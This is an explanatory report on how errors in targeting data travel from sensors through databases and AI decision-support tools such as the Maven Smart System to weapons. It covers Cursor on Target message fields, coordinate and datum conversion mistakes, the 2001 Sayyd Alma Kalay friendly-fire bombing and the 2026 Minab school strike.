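# Errors in targeting data shared between AI systems, people and weapons: how they spread, how they are caught and who answers for them

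## How targeting data travels from a sensor to a weapon

Armed forces use targeting data to find, identify and strike targets. It records what a target is, where it is, and when a sensor or person last observed it. Few weapons collect all of this data themselves. A drone, satellite or radar detects an object, computers and analysts process the report, and a crew or guided weapon elsewhere acts on the result. The kill chain is the military term for the whole sequence, from finding a target to assessing the strike.

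Most of the later steps in the chain use the report without any new observation of the object, so an early error in a coordinate or label can reach the weapon uncorrected. Armed forces now use AI in several of these steps, but most of the accidents that investigators have documented best involved either no AI or AI whose role is disputed. These accidents are still relevant because they arose in the same kinds of sensors, databases and radio networks that the newer software relies on.

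### From detection to delivery

Suppose a drone flies over a missile launcher parked beside a road. The drone's computer calculates the launcher's location from the drone's own position and the angle of its camera. An analyst may then identify the object on the video, or a computer-vision model may draw a box around it and label it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes deep-learning models that pick out weapons, soldiers, tanks and aircraft in live sensor feeds, and others that process phone calls, radio broadcasts and social-media posts.

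The system now has a track for the launcher, a running estimate of its position, motion and identity, filed under a number. Other sensors may have reported the same launcher, and software or staff must merge ("fuse") the reports that belong together. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the example of a radar that measures a vehicle at 45 mph and a camera tracker that measures one at 38 mph. Both readings probably come from the same vehicle, because the two instruments have different delays and viewing angles, but a system without a rule for that pair of sensors may show two vehicles.

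Next, an analyst or a program proposes the launcher as a target. The drone's estimate of the launcher's location may not be accurate enough for a guided bomb. If so, specialists measure the location again in precise imagery, a step called mensuration. Staff, often using software, match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby. Someone with the authority to approve the strike then approves or refuses it. The data then goes to a crew, or straight into a weapon that steers itself to the coordinates.

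The data moves between these steps over data links, which are radio networks that units use to exchange positions, identities and orders in fixed message formats. According to the manual *Understanding Voice+Data Link Networking*, these networks carry data from radar, sonar, electronic warfare equipment, visual observation, units' reports about themselves, and identification friend or foe (IFF) systems. An IFF system sends a coded radio signal to an aircraft, vehicle or ship and identifies it as friendly if it returns a valid reply.

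Link 16 is the main data link in NATO. Its specification ran to 7,000 pages by 2005, and Butler (2005), who was promoting a simpler format, wrote in *The Developer's Guide to Cursor on Target* that nobody had implemented all of it in twenty years. Two systems that implement different parts of a standard cannot exchange everything in it, and a gateway between two different links has to fit one format's fields into the other's. *Common Message Sets Across Data Links*, a research summary from the US Naval Postgraduate School, warns that a track passed between links in this way can lose the fidelity its users need to employ a weapon.

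### What a target message carries

Butler's simpler format was Cursor on Target (CoT). He devised it in 2002 at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, and by his count more than a hundred systems could use it three years later. It has only twelve required fields, which makes it easy to see what a target message contains. Kristan, Hamalainen and colleagues (2009), in *Cursor-on-Target Message Router User's Guide*, print a sample message with these main fields:

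| Field | Sample value | Meaning | How it can change or go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| `uid` | J-01334 | A name for the object, the same in every report about it | Other systems use their own numbers, and the list that connects them is optional |
| `type` | a-h-A-M-F-U-M | A hostile military aircraft, with codes for the kind of aircraft | A receiver with an older list of types may understand only the first few letters |
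| `lat`, `lon`, `hae` | 30.0090027, −85.9578735, −42.6 m | Latitude, longitude, and height above a smooth model of the Earth | Another system may convert them to a different grid or height reference |
| `ce`, `le` | 45.3 m, 99.5 m | Stated horizontal and vertical error | A sender that has no estimate enters 9999999; another format may define the error differently |
| `time`, `start`, `stale` | 11:43:38, 11:43:38, 11:45:38 | When a system generated the report, and the period for which it is valid | A relay can write in a new time |
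| `how` | (absent) | How the sender obtained the coordinates | The sample omits it, although the guide lists it as required |
| `detail` | (empty) | Optional extras: speed, remarks, the systems that handled the message | Users add and remove entries |

The latitude in the sample has seven decimal places, a precision of about a centimetre on the ground, but the stated error, `ce`, is 45 metres. If a receiving system has no field for `ce`, its operator sees a position that looks exact to the centimetre, with no warning of the error. Butler considered coordinates nearly useless without an error figure and complained that relatively few systems supplied one.

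The error figure can also arrive unchanged but be read as a different quantity. Butler defines `ce` as the radius of a cylinder that encloses the object with "1-sigma" certainty, and he adds the object's size to the uncertainty of its position. The documentation of a video encoder, Haivision's *Makito X Encoder*, pairs `ce` with a field for CE90, the radius of the circle around a reported position that should contain the true position 90% of the time. If we ignore the object's size and assume that errors follow a bell curve and that one sigma means one standard deviation along each axis, the 45.3-metre circle contains the true position about 39% of the time, and the 90% circle has a radius of about 97 metres. A device that copied the `ce` value into the CE90 field without rescaling it would understate the likely target location error, the distance between the target's reported and true positions,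 by more than half.

The message describes an object's identity more crudely than its position. One letter in `type` marks the object as friend, neutral, suspect, hostile, unknown or another category, and the basic message has no field for how sure the sender is. Butler left that field out on purpose because he thought any single figure would mislead. He explained that he might be 98% certain that an object outside his office was a tree, but only 70% certain that it was a red oak. Without the field, a doubtful match by a software model and a positive identification by a trained observer can both arrive as "h" for hostile, unless the sender chooses the weaker code for "suspect".

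The time fields have a similar gap. `time` records when a system generated the message, which can be long after anybody looked at the object. A program that sends out an old database entry today can give it today's time. When two messages about the same object disagree, CoT systems treat the one with the later timestamp as more current, which works only if the systems' clocks agree.

Provenance, the record of where data came from, when, and what was done to it, depends mostly on two fields. The `how` field has separate codes for coordinates that came from GPS, mensuration, a person's estimate or retyping. The `detail` field contains "flow tags", which list the systems that have handled the message, with times. Neither field is secure. A MITRE briefing, *Cursor On Target*, describes users adding and removing details as they need. The router in the guide by Kristan and colleagues can delete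 a field and everything under it, set a field to a new value, or write a new timestamp before it passes the message on.

A worked example in the same guide shows why this matters for approval. A program named RainDrop measures a target's coordinates in stereo imagery, and a second program, ADOCS, collects the necessary approvals. The router checks each hostile target from RainDrop for an ADOCS flow tag. If the tag is missing, the router sends the message to ADOCS; otherwise, it treats the target as approved and forwards it to the unit waiting for targets. The rule tests only whether the tag exists, and in one of the guide's sample edits the router writes a flow tag of its own. The example shows how such a rule can work, but because the router was a proof of concept, it provides no evidence of how often one fails in service.

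### Where AI sits: the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, is the best-known AI product in the American kill chain. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to label drone imagery. According to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story, Maven analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and uses AI to identify possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles. On its screen, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), yellow boxes mark potential targets, blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, and a tool proposes which aircraft or other platform, and which munition, should go to each target. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute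 RUSI, also lists collateral damage estimates and post-strike assessment among Maven's functions. Maven therefore has tools for almost every step that the launcher's data went through, though RUSI notes that the degree of automation varies from task to task.

Maven had over 100,000 users in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. Using fewer systems should mean fewer translations between formats, which removes one source of error. But many more people now see the same picture, including any errors in it. In March the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a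 program of record, with stable long-term funding, by the end of September. Harper, writing eight days before that deadline, did not report the change as complete.

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Military Times, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that in the first 24 hours Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates and enabled US forces to hit more than 1,000 targets. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, later credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is roughly 340 a day. Feinberg's order moved oversight of Maven to Stanley's office, so Stanley has an interest in the claim. Neither account shows how much of the work the software did. "Generated coordinates" could mean that Maven found a new target, or that it produced a position for a building that analysts had listed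 years before.

Military Times also reported that Maven contains Claude, a large language model from the company Anthropic, and uses it to rank targets by strategic importance and to draft legal justifications for strikes. RUSI's analysts, however, attribute Claude's role in targeting to press reports, and write that the degree of human oversight over the AI functions in Iran remains unclear. It is also unclear whether Claude is still part of Maven. Newsmax reported that by March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over the model's safety guardrails. RUSI later described the separation as complex and still going on, and Harper's September article doesn't name any language model.

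Language models could also take over merging reports. Davidovic argues that agents, programs in which a language model plans the steps and operates other software, are well suited to data fusion because they can choose for themselves which sensor to consult next. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for developing agents for uses including "kill chain execution". It is hard to tell how far anyone has progressed in building such agents. Davidovic's main example is Lattice, a system from the US company Anduril that fuses data from thousands of sensors, but she finds no public evidence that it has a language-model agent at its core.

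### Who or what receives the data

Newsmax reports that Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. On that account, Maven is an AI decision-support system, which detects, ranks or describes targets, or proposes weapons for them, while a person decides whether to strike. An automated weapon, once activated, completes some or all of its engagement without further human input. An autonomous weapon goes further by selecting and engaging targets itself.

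The amount of AI in a system is a poor guide to whether it only supports decisions or can carry out a strike itself. A cruise missile that flies to stored coordinates needs no AI, but it can finish its task alone after launch. Maven uses a lot of AI, but Palantir says it does not carry out strikes. Wood and colleagues discuss decision support and weapons separately because criticisms of one often don't apply to the other. Some weapons fall in between. In "last mile targeting", AI guides a weapon that has only limited autonomy or has lost its connection to its operator. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final strike decision to a human operator.

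How an error spreads depends a lot on who or what receives the data. A pilot who gets the launcher's coordinates can point a camera at the spot, see a bus where the launcher should be, and radio back to ask, though darkness, cloud, distance and hurry make this harder. An automated receiver can mostly check only what its designers anticipated. For example, it can compare a CoT message's `stale` time with its own clock and reject an expired order, and CoT has reply codes for rejected and stale requests. But a message with a wrong position still passes that test if its format is valid and its timestamp is recent. Some weapons carry a seeker that can look for an object of the expected shape, but this helps little if the expected shape came from the same faulty report.

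Whoever receives the data, three questions sort out what may be wrong with it:

- **Is the position right?** The launcher may be real and hostile, and the coordinates may belong to the house next door.
- **Is the identity right?** The coordinates may be exact, and the vehicle may be a friendly one or a civilian lorry.
- **Is the information still true?** The launcher may have driven away an hour ago. A building may have changed its use years ago, as preliminary findings suggest happened before the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in which the part that AI played is in dispute.

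## Errors in coordinates and their conversion

A target's position can be wrong because a sensor measured it imprecisely, or because someone wrote, read or converted a good measurement incorrectly. Measurement errors are usually metres or tens of metres, and engineers can estimate their size in advance. A conversion mistake can move the point by many kilometres, and the resulting message looks the same as a correct one.

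Errors in coordinates and their conversion matter more than they once did. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) says that coordinates used to serve only as a "cueing" device to get a weapon system into the proper area, but had since become a major component of a weapon's accuracy. The student guide of the Joint Targeting School (2017), which trains American targeting staff, calls bombs that steer only by satellite navigation "obedient" rather than "smart". Such a bomb cannot detect that its coordinates belong to a different building.

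### Ways of writing a position

Latitude gives a point's distance north or south of the equator as an angle, and longitude does the same east or west of a line through Greenwich. A degree divides into 60 minutes and a minute into 60 seconds, but many systems use decimals instead. These three notations all describe the same latitude:

- 34°30'30" (degrees, minutes and seconds)
- 34°30.50' (degrees and decimal minutes)
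- 34.5083° (decimal degrees)

On the ground, a degree of latitude is about 111 km, a minute about 1.85 km and a second about 31 m. Lines of longitude get closer together towards the poles, so a second of longitude is about 26 m at this latitude.

Armies often prefer the Military Grid Reference System, which gives positions in metres instead of angles. In the made-up reference 42S WD 12345 67890, "42S" is a large zone and "WD" is a square within it, 100 km on each side. The point lies 12,345 m east of the square's western edge and 67,890 m north of its southern edge. All ten digits identify a square one metre across, eight digits a ten-metre square, and six digits a hundred-metre square.

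Small slips in any of these notations produce another valid position:

| Mistake | Intended | Received | How far the point moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing degrees, minutes and seconds as a decimal | 34°30'30" | 34.3030° | 22.8 km south |
| Reading decimal minutes as minutes and seconds | 34°30.50' | 34°30'50" | 616 m north |
| Swapping two digits of a grid reference | 12345 67890 | 13245 67890 | 900 m east |
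| Cutting a grid reference to eight digits | 12345 67890 | 1234 6789 | 5 m west |
| Cutting a grid reference to six digits | 12345 67890 | 123 678 | 101 m south-west |

The largest error in the table comes from typing minutes and seconds as if they were decimal digits of a degree. Thirty minutes and thirty seconds make 30/60 + 30/3600 of a degree, or 0.5083. Someone who types the digits straight after a decimal point enters 0.3030, which is about 0.2 degrees too low. The size of the error varies with the position. Typing 34°00'10" as 34.0010 moves the point about 200 m, while typing 34°59'59" as 34.5959 moves it about 45 km.

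The 616-metre error arises when the reader takes .50 of a minute, which is 30 seconds, for 50 seconds. If the longitude also ends in .50 and the reader makes the same mistake, the point also moves about 510 m east or west, and the total error is about 800 m.

Cutting digits from a grid reference does less harm if the receiver knows that the shortened reference describes a square. If a program needs ten digits and fills the missing ones with zeros, it treats the square's south-western corner as the target. For the six-digit reference in the table, that corner is 101 m from the real target. The error for a six-digit reference can reach about 140 m.

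### Datums and heights

Coordinates also depend on a datum, a model of the Earth's shape and position, so the same numbers on two datums describe two different places on the ground. Older American maps use the North American Datum of 1927 (NAD 27). The National Geodetic Survey's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that NAD 27 is based on an ellipsoid (a slightly flattened sphere) from 1866. NAD 83, which replaced NAD 27, uses a newer ellipsoid and agrees to within a metre or two with WGS 84, the datum of GPS.

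According to the US Geological Survey (USGS) in *How large is the North American Datum of 1927 (NAD 27)*, confusing the two datums typically shifts latitude and longitude lines by 10 to 100 m on the ground in the 48 contiguous states. Values in UTM, the metric grid that underlies the military one, generally shift by more, around 200 m. The same mistake can therefore cause a larger error in a grid reference than in a latitude and longitude.

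The correction between two datums varies from place to place, so a unit cannot apply one standard correction everywhere. The Naval Postgraduate School found that the latitude shift between NAD 27 and an early satellite datum runs from about −18 m in the north-west to about +40 m in the south-east. The longitude shift varies by 140 to 210 m. Software can calculate the right correction for each place, but only if the message includes the datum its coordinates use.

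Height has a similar problem. A GPS receiver first calculates height above the ellipsoid, because that smooth surface is easy to describe mathematically. Maps usually give height above mean sea level, which rises and dips because the Earth's mass is unevenly spread. The two surfaces are up to about 100 m apart, depending on location. If someone enters a height from a map in a field for ellipsoid height, it will be wrong by the distance between the two surfaces at that location.

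An error in the target's height can make a weapon hit a neighbouring house even when the latitude and longitude are correct, and the miss is larger when the weapon arrives at a shallower angle. If the height is wrong by *h*, the point of impact moves horizontally by *h* divided by the tangent of the impact angle. A 30-metre height error moves it by about 5 m for a weapon that descends at 80 degrees, 17 m at 60 degrees and 52 m at 30 degrees. The weapon lands short of the target if the stated height is too low and beyond it if the height is too high.

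### Target location error and what CE90 leaves out

Testers measure target location error by comparing the reported position with a better measurement, such as a survey, because nobody knows the true position perfectly. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Target Location Error (TLE)* describes the standard method, in which testers subtract one position from the other, split the difference into north, east and down, and combine north and east into one horizontal figure, keeping the vertical error separate.

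That works for a point that somebody has surveyed. For a new target, a system can only estimate the likely size of the error. The usual horizontal measure is CE90, the radius of the circle around the reported position that has a 90% chance of containing the true one. If the errors follow the same bell curve in every direction, with standard deviation σ along each axis, the chance that the true position lies within a radius *R* is 1 − exp(−*R*²/2σ²). Setting this to 0.9 gives *R* = σ√(2 ln 10), or about 2.15σ. The vertical equivalent, LE90, is about 1.64 times the vertical standard deviation because it involves only one dimension.

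Some documents combine horizontal and vertical error in one measure. A caption from Fort Sill, the home of the US Army's artillery school, in Wood (2016), *Target Location Error 90*, defines TLE90 as a three-dimensional region that includes both. A reader who mistakes a TLE90 figure for a CE90 figure is confusing two different quantities. The `ce` field in Cursor on Target causes a similar confusion.

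The total of several independent errors is the square root of the sum of their squares. A soldier might locate a target with a GPS receiver, a compass and a laser rangefinder. If his own position has a CE90 of 6 m and his measurement of the direction and distance to the target adds another 8 m, the total is √(6² + 8²) = 10 m. This is less than the 14 m that simple addition gives, because the two errors sometimes partly cancel. The larger error contributes more to the total, so halving the 8 m reduces the total to 7.2 m, while halving the 6 m reduces it only to 8.5 m.

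This is why more accurate bombs alone did not solve the problem. If a sensor's CE90 is 50 m and the weapon's is 5 m, the total is 50.25 m, and even a perfect weapon would reduce the total by only about 25 cm. *Integrated Fire Support* (2004), a US Defense Science Board report, accordingly called for reducing sensors' target location error to a level comparable to the weapon's error.

Two measurements can agree and still be wrong if their errors share a cause. If two analysts measure a target in the same misaligned image, the misalignment shifts both answers by the same amount. Their answers will nearly match, which can be mistaken for confirmation.

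The calculation doesn't account for conversion mistakes. Suppose the soldier's target has a latitude of 34°30.50' and a CE90 of 10 m, and an operator enters the latitude as 34°30'50". The point is now 616 m from where the soldier measured it, but its CE90 field still contains 10 m because nobody has remeasured it. Root-sum-of-squares combines random errors whose spread somebody has estimated. The misreading moves this target by the same distance in the same direction every time, so it isn't random, and nobody included it in the estimate because nobody knew about it.

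Taken at face value, the CE90 field seems to rule out an error of 616 m. If position errors follow the bell curve, the chance that the true position lies more than *k* times the CE90 away is 10^(−*k*²). For a 10-metre CE90, that is one in ten thousand beyond 20 m and one in a billion beyond 30 m.

The accuracy field describes how precise the original measurement was, not whether the coordinates are still correct. The US Joint Targeting School still tells students to consider target coordinates incomplete without circular and vertical errors at the 90% level. It adds that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, when validating software for measuring coordinates, judges how faithful these error estimates are across a range of situations. This validation is useful, but it cannot cover errors introduced when someone retypes the coordinates.

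### The bombing at Sayyd Alma Kalay

On 5 December 2001, an American B-52 bombed American soldiers and their Afghan allies near Kandahar. AI played no part in the accident. According to the usual explanation, a GPS receiver displayed its own position after someone changed its battery, and an airman passed that position to the bomber as the target.

The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* reconstructs the events of 5 December from interviews with Afghan witnesses and Captain Jason Amerine, who led a Special Forces team. Amerine's men were escorting Hamid Karzai, whom delegates in Germany were about to name Afghanistan's interim leader. They had been fighting since 3 December for a village ten miles from Kandahar, and a second team joined them on the night of the 4th. The next morning, Taliban fighters still held ridges across the river, and a commander from the second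 team called for airstrikes. An Air Force airman calculated the distance to the enemy and radioed coordinates to the aircraft.

At about 9:30 the B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a bomb with a satellite-guidance kit. It landed right beside a group of Karzai's fighters, about 100 feet from the clinic the Americans were using as a headquarters. The explosion killed three American soldiers, and flying glass cut Karzai in the schoolhouse next door. The Pentagon initially counted five or six Afghan dead. Local fighters and Karzai's brother put the number at about 25, and a spokesman for US Central Command, which ran the war, told the newspaper he had no reason to challenge their account.

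Officials did not know at first what had gone wrong. PBS's *Soldiers Killed in "Friendly Fire" Incident* (2001) reports that Rear Admiral John Stufflebeem called the bomb "errant" that day and said he did not know the exact coordinates of its intended target. He also said it landed about 100 m from the anti-Taliban fighters, but witnesses later contradicted this. Keeter reported that Central Command and the Air Force set up a team to review the accident.

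The battery explanation appeared in *The Washington Post* the following March. Loeb (2002), in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, attributes it to one unnamed senior defense official, who described these steps:

1. The controller used a military GPS receiver, known as a "plugger", to calculate the Taliban position in minutes and seconds for a Navy F/A-18 fighter.
2. A few minutes later the B-52 approached. Its crew needed the position in decimal degrees, so the controller did a second calculation.
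3. He had finished the calculation and recorded the position when the receiver's battery died.
4. He replaced the battery. The receiver came back on displaying its own location, as its makers had programmed it to do.
5. He did not realise this, and read the displayed coordinates to the bomber.

The Los Angeles Times, also citing anonymous defense officials, gives the same cause. It reports that the airman failed to re-enter the target's coordinates after changing the batteries. Loeb calls him a combat controller, but the Los Angeles Times says he belonged to a tactical air control party, whose training was a level below a combat controller's. The newspapers' agreement about the battery is some evidence for that cause, but both stories may come from the same officials or the same internal briefing. Amerine saw the explosion, but the newspaper does not quote him on how the coordinates went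 wrong.

The Los Angeles Times reports that the man holding the receiver survived and that there is no record of any wound. But if the receiver showed its own location and the bomb hit that location accurately, he should have been very close to the explosion. Neither newspaper explains this. He may have walked away after reading out the numbers, or the receiver may have been somewhere else.

The official findings made public that spring did not settle the matter. When Loeb's story appeared, Central Command declined to comment because its review was not finished. Five days later the Pentagon released some of its findings on ten accidents in Afghanistan. Jelinek (2002), reporting for the Associated Press, writes that communications and procedural errors by US forces caused some of the accidents and that others were still under review, but gives no finding on this bombing. The claim that the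 airman sent his own side's position is well supported. The battery change is a credible explanation, but it comes from anonymous officials.

Later retellings changed the story. Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire* describes the receiver itself "transmitting" the wrong aim point to the bomber, whereas in Loeb's account the controller called it in. The Christian Science Monitor's *In era of high-tech warfare, 'friendly fire' risk grows* links the battery change to a different bombing, near Mazar-e Sharif in northern Afghanistan.

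If Loeb's official was right, the format of the coordinates contributed to the accident even though no conversion went wrong. The controller already had a position for the Taliban in minutes and seconds, but the next aircraft needed decimal degrees, so he used the receiver again, and the battery died during that extra step. The coordinates he then sent were for the wrong place, although they were correctly formatted, recent and probably accurate to within metres.

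### Checks, and the mistakes that get past them

If every unit and aircraft used the same notation, datum and height reference, most of the mistakes in the table above would disappear, and so would the second calculation at Sayyd Alma Kalay. But the shared format has to suit the task. The Joint Targeting School recommends that allied forces all use GARS to describe areas, to avoid confusion about which system a report uses. It warns against using GARS for targets, because the smallest GARS cell is five minutes of latitude by five of longitude, or roughly 9 km by 8 km in southern Afghanistan. A common format also doesn't prevent someone from sending correctly written coordinates for the wrong place.

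Sending coordinates directly from one computer to another prevents people from misreading or mistyping them, though software along the way, such as a language model, might still change them. Direct transfer passes on any earlier mistake. If the receiver at Sayyd Alma Kalay had been connected to the B-52, it could have sent the same fatal coordinates. Automatic conversion also changes the pattern of errors. A tired operator may get one target wrong, whereas a program with the wrong datum setting gets every target wrong by a similar distance. Such a consistent error is easier to find after several misses but does more damage before then.

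**Range checks.** Software can reject a latitude above 90 degrees, or minutes and seconds of 60 or more. This catches some misread decimal minutes, such as 34°30.75' read as 34°30'75", but decimals from .00 to .59 still look like valid seconds. If all final digits are equally likely, the check misses 60% of such misreadings in a single coordinate, and 36% when both latitude and longitude are misread. It never catches degrees, minutes and seconds typed as a decimal, because any digits can follow a decimal point.

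A better program can check whether a position is plausible by comparing it with other facts. A soldier with a rangefinder cannot have measured a target 23 km away, so a limit on the distance between observer and target would catch the largest error in the table, but it would miss most 600-metre errors. The program can also compare the target's stated height with a terrain map. This helps in mountains but hardly at all on a plain, where a point 600 m away may have the same height.

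In the accident at Sayyd Alma Kalay, the most useful safeguard would have been a warning that the target's coordinates matched the sender's own. The program would need the sender's position, which a voice call over the radio does not supply automatically. The warning would also need a sensible threshold. Troops often ask for bombs close to their own position because the enemy is close, and if the program warns them every time, they will learn to dismiss it.

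In a read-back, the person who receives the coordinates repeats them, and the sender confirms that they match. This catches misheard and mistyped digits, but not errors in the sender's own copy. If a restarted receiver displays the wrong coordinates, a controller who checks the read-back against that display will find that they match. He can catch the error by checking against coordinates he wrote down before the battery died. Both people also have to say the units. Otherwise they can agree on every digit and still mean points 616 m apart, because "three four, three zero, five zero" fits both 34°30.50' and 34°30'50".

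**Comparison with imagery.** Someone plots the coordinates on a map or recent image and looks for the target that the message describes. This is the only one of these checks that compares the coordinates with the ground itself, and it can reveal mistakes of any origin. At Sayyd Alma Kalay the Taliban were across the river from the Americans, so a plotted point on the near bank would have looked wrong to anyone who knew that. The check works less well for small errors. A 50-metre datum shift in a town can move the point from one flat-roofed house to a similar one, and a misaligned image can hide the shift or create one. Even with the correct coordinates, people can match a description to the wrong building, as the American crew that attacked a hospital in Kunduz in 2015 did. An older image may also show a target that has since moved.

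The Joint Targeting School describes precise measurement of coordinates as slow, labour-intensive work that only certified staff may do, and warns that people make mistakes when they have to rush it. Crews can also skip the final check of the target. In June 2003 a B-52 bombed US Marines in Djibouti and killed one. A confidential Air Force report obtained by the Washington Times (2004) found that the navigators had let their cross hairs settle on a friendly position and then skipped the step of confirming that they were on the correct target. The report held the bomb-targeting crew solely responsible, but the Air Force later opened a second investigation.

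## Outdated records in target databases: the Minab school strike

A strike with exact coordinates can still hit the wrong target if the target record describes a building as it was ten years ago. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and officials have told reporters that US records still listed it as a military site. Staff prepared the strikes with the Maven Smart System, but how far its AI contributed to the mistake is disputed.

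### What a target record contains

Armed forces compile records of fixed targets, such as bases, bridges and radar stations, years before any war. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the database of potential targets and assigns each one a "basic encyclopedia" entry. A record needs at least a name, coordinates and a category for the site's function. It should also include the dates of the latest image and the last review by an analyst.

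A building's coordinates stay correct for as long as it stands, but its category can become wrong when new occupants move in. If an analyst renews an entry without looking at a new image, the new review date makes the record seem current although nobody has checked the building.

Planners then reuse the record. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual process for "deliberate" targets, which planners choose in advance. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of targets that the United States has built up over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look at the targets again. If they notice an anomaly, they normally ask for a closer review, in which computer-vision software compares satellite images for changes. The software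 therefore examines a site only after a person has become suspicious of it.

Target vetting is a separate check in which intelligence staff confirm that the information behind a proposed target is accurate. US doctrine makes it optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. It is still unclear whether Centcom vetted the Minab site.

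### MIDB and its delayed successor

The main American target database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). It dates from the 1980s, and analysts still enter much of its data by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) plans to replace it with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which uses AI, but the replacement is years behind schedule. The Decoder reports that in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one.

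Old records were a problem before the Pentagon started Project Maven. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told reporters that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. A new database alone would not solve the problem of old records, because someone still has to judge what a changed building is now used for.

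MIDB and MARS mark records that need review. *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Straight Arrow News' summary of a July CNN investigation, reports that some Iranian target records carried warnings that their information was out of date. The system therefore had a form of expiry date before the war began.

### How the school stayed on the list

Satellite images show that the building stood inside the IRGC compound in 2013. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated it from the base by 2016. An analysis by *The Washington Post*, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the dividing wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area appears on Google Earth from 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The newspapers' dates differ by a year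 or two, but all of them mean that the school had been separate from the base for at least eight years by the time of the strike. Nobody has established exactly when the school opened.

The following account relies on unnamed officials. The fullest version is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on people directly involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. It reports that an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and logged comments about them in a tool that was not connected to the main target database. The Decoder adds that staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

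The analyst's note is not public, but its wording matters. If it only mentioned a new wall, later reviewers would have had to work out that the building was no longer military. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Tim Kaine assumes the warning was much clearer (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026). He asks why the school stayed on the list for years after American intelligence "warned that it should be removed". He also asks what formal procedure analysts have for reporting such a concern, which a link between two databases would not provide.

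The Decoder, citing *The New York Times*, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which dates it to about 2019. The walls and the pitch were already there by then, so if the figure is right, old imagery cannot be the whole explanation. In that case, someone must have failed to look closely or to connect the changes with the building's category. CNN's sources described records more than ten years old. Both figures could be correct, since a record can have a newer image attached to an older description.

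In late February, analysts had thousands of records to update and could not finish before the war began. According to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), another summary of CNN's report, they started with moving targets and sites that threatened US forces, and left fixed facilities until later. This order makes sense for tracking positions, because a mobile launcher can leave within the hour, but it neglects changes in how a building is used. Meanwhile Centcom had put the IRGC's navy high on its target list, and the Minab site became one of the recommended targets for the first day even though its record was a low priority for updating.

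CNN's three sources said that senior commanders approved some strikes despite the warnings. Two of the sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. One source said, "It was obviously old info" (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). None of the summaries of CNN's report explains whether the warning was specific to this record or appeared on so many records that staff had stopped paying attention to it.

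Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which provided another check on targets, by roughly 90%. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. The officials told Bloomberg that no one from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were never mandatory. They include mapping the civilian surroundings, which might have revealed the school, though the officials could not say whether a review would have been enough.

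Several people looked at the target, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that they stayed highly confident in its military label at every stage. If they all relied on the same record, their agreement was weak evidence that the label was correct, just as two matching measurements from one misaligned image would be weak evidence that the measurement was correct.

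### The strike and its victims

Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian working week. Bloomberg counts two Tomahawk cruise missiles on the school and its grounds, while Just Security, an online law and policy journal, counts three. Satellite images described by Newswav show at least six precise strikes inside the naval compound and a seventh that appears to have hit the school directly. Munitions experts judged that missile fragments shown in photographs were consistent with a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate them.

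The pattern of hits suggests that the missiles went where planners sent them. A US official told *The Washington Post* that the cause was probably an intelligence error "on the target location", which could mean bad coordinates. But a direct hit on a building that used to be part of the compound fits a misidentified target much better. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a March CNN report by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, also traces the error to outdated information that Centcom used to create the coordinates.

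The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, although several news organisations reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the US was probably at fault. President Trump first suggested Iran was to blame and later said that people might never be able to say what happened.

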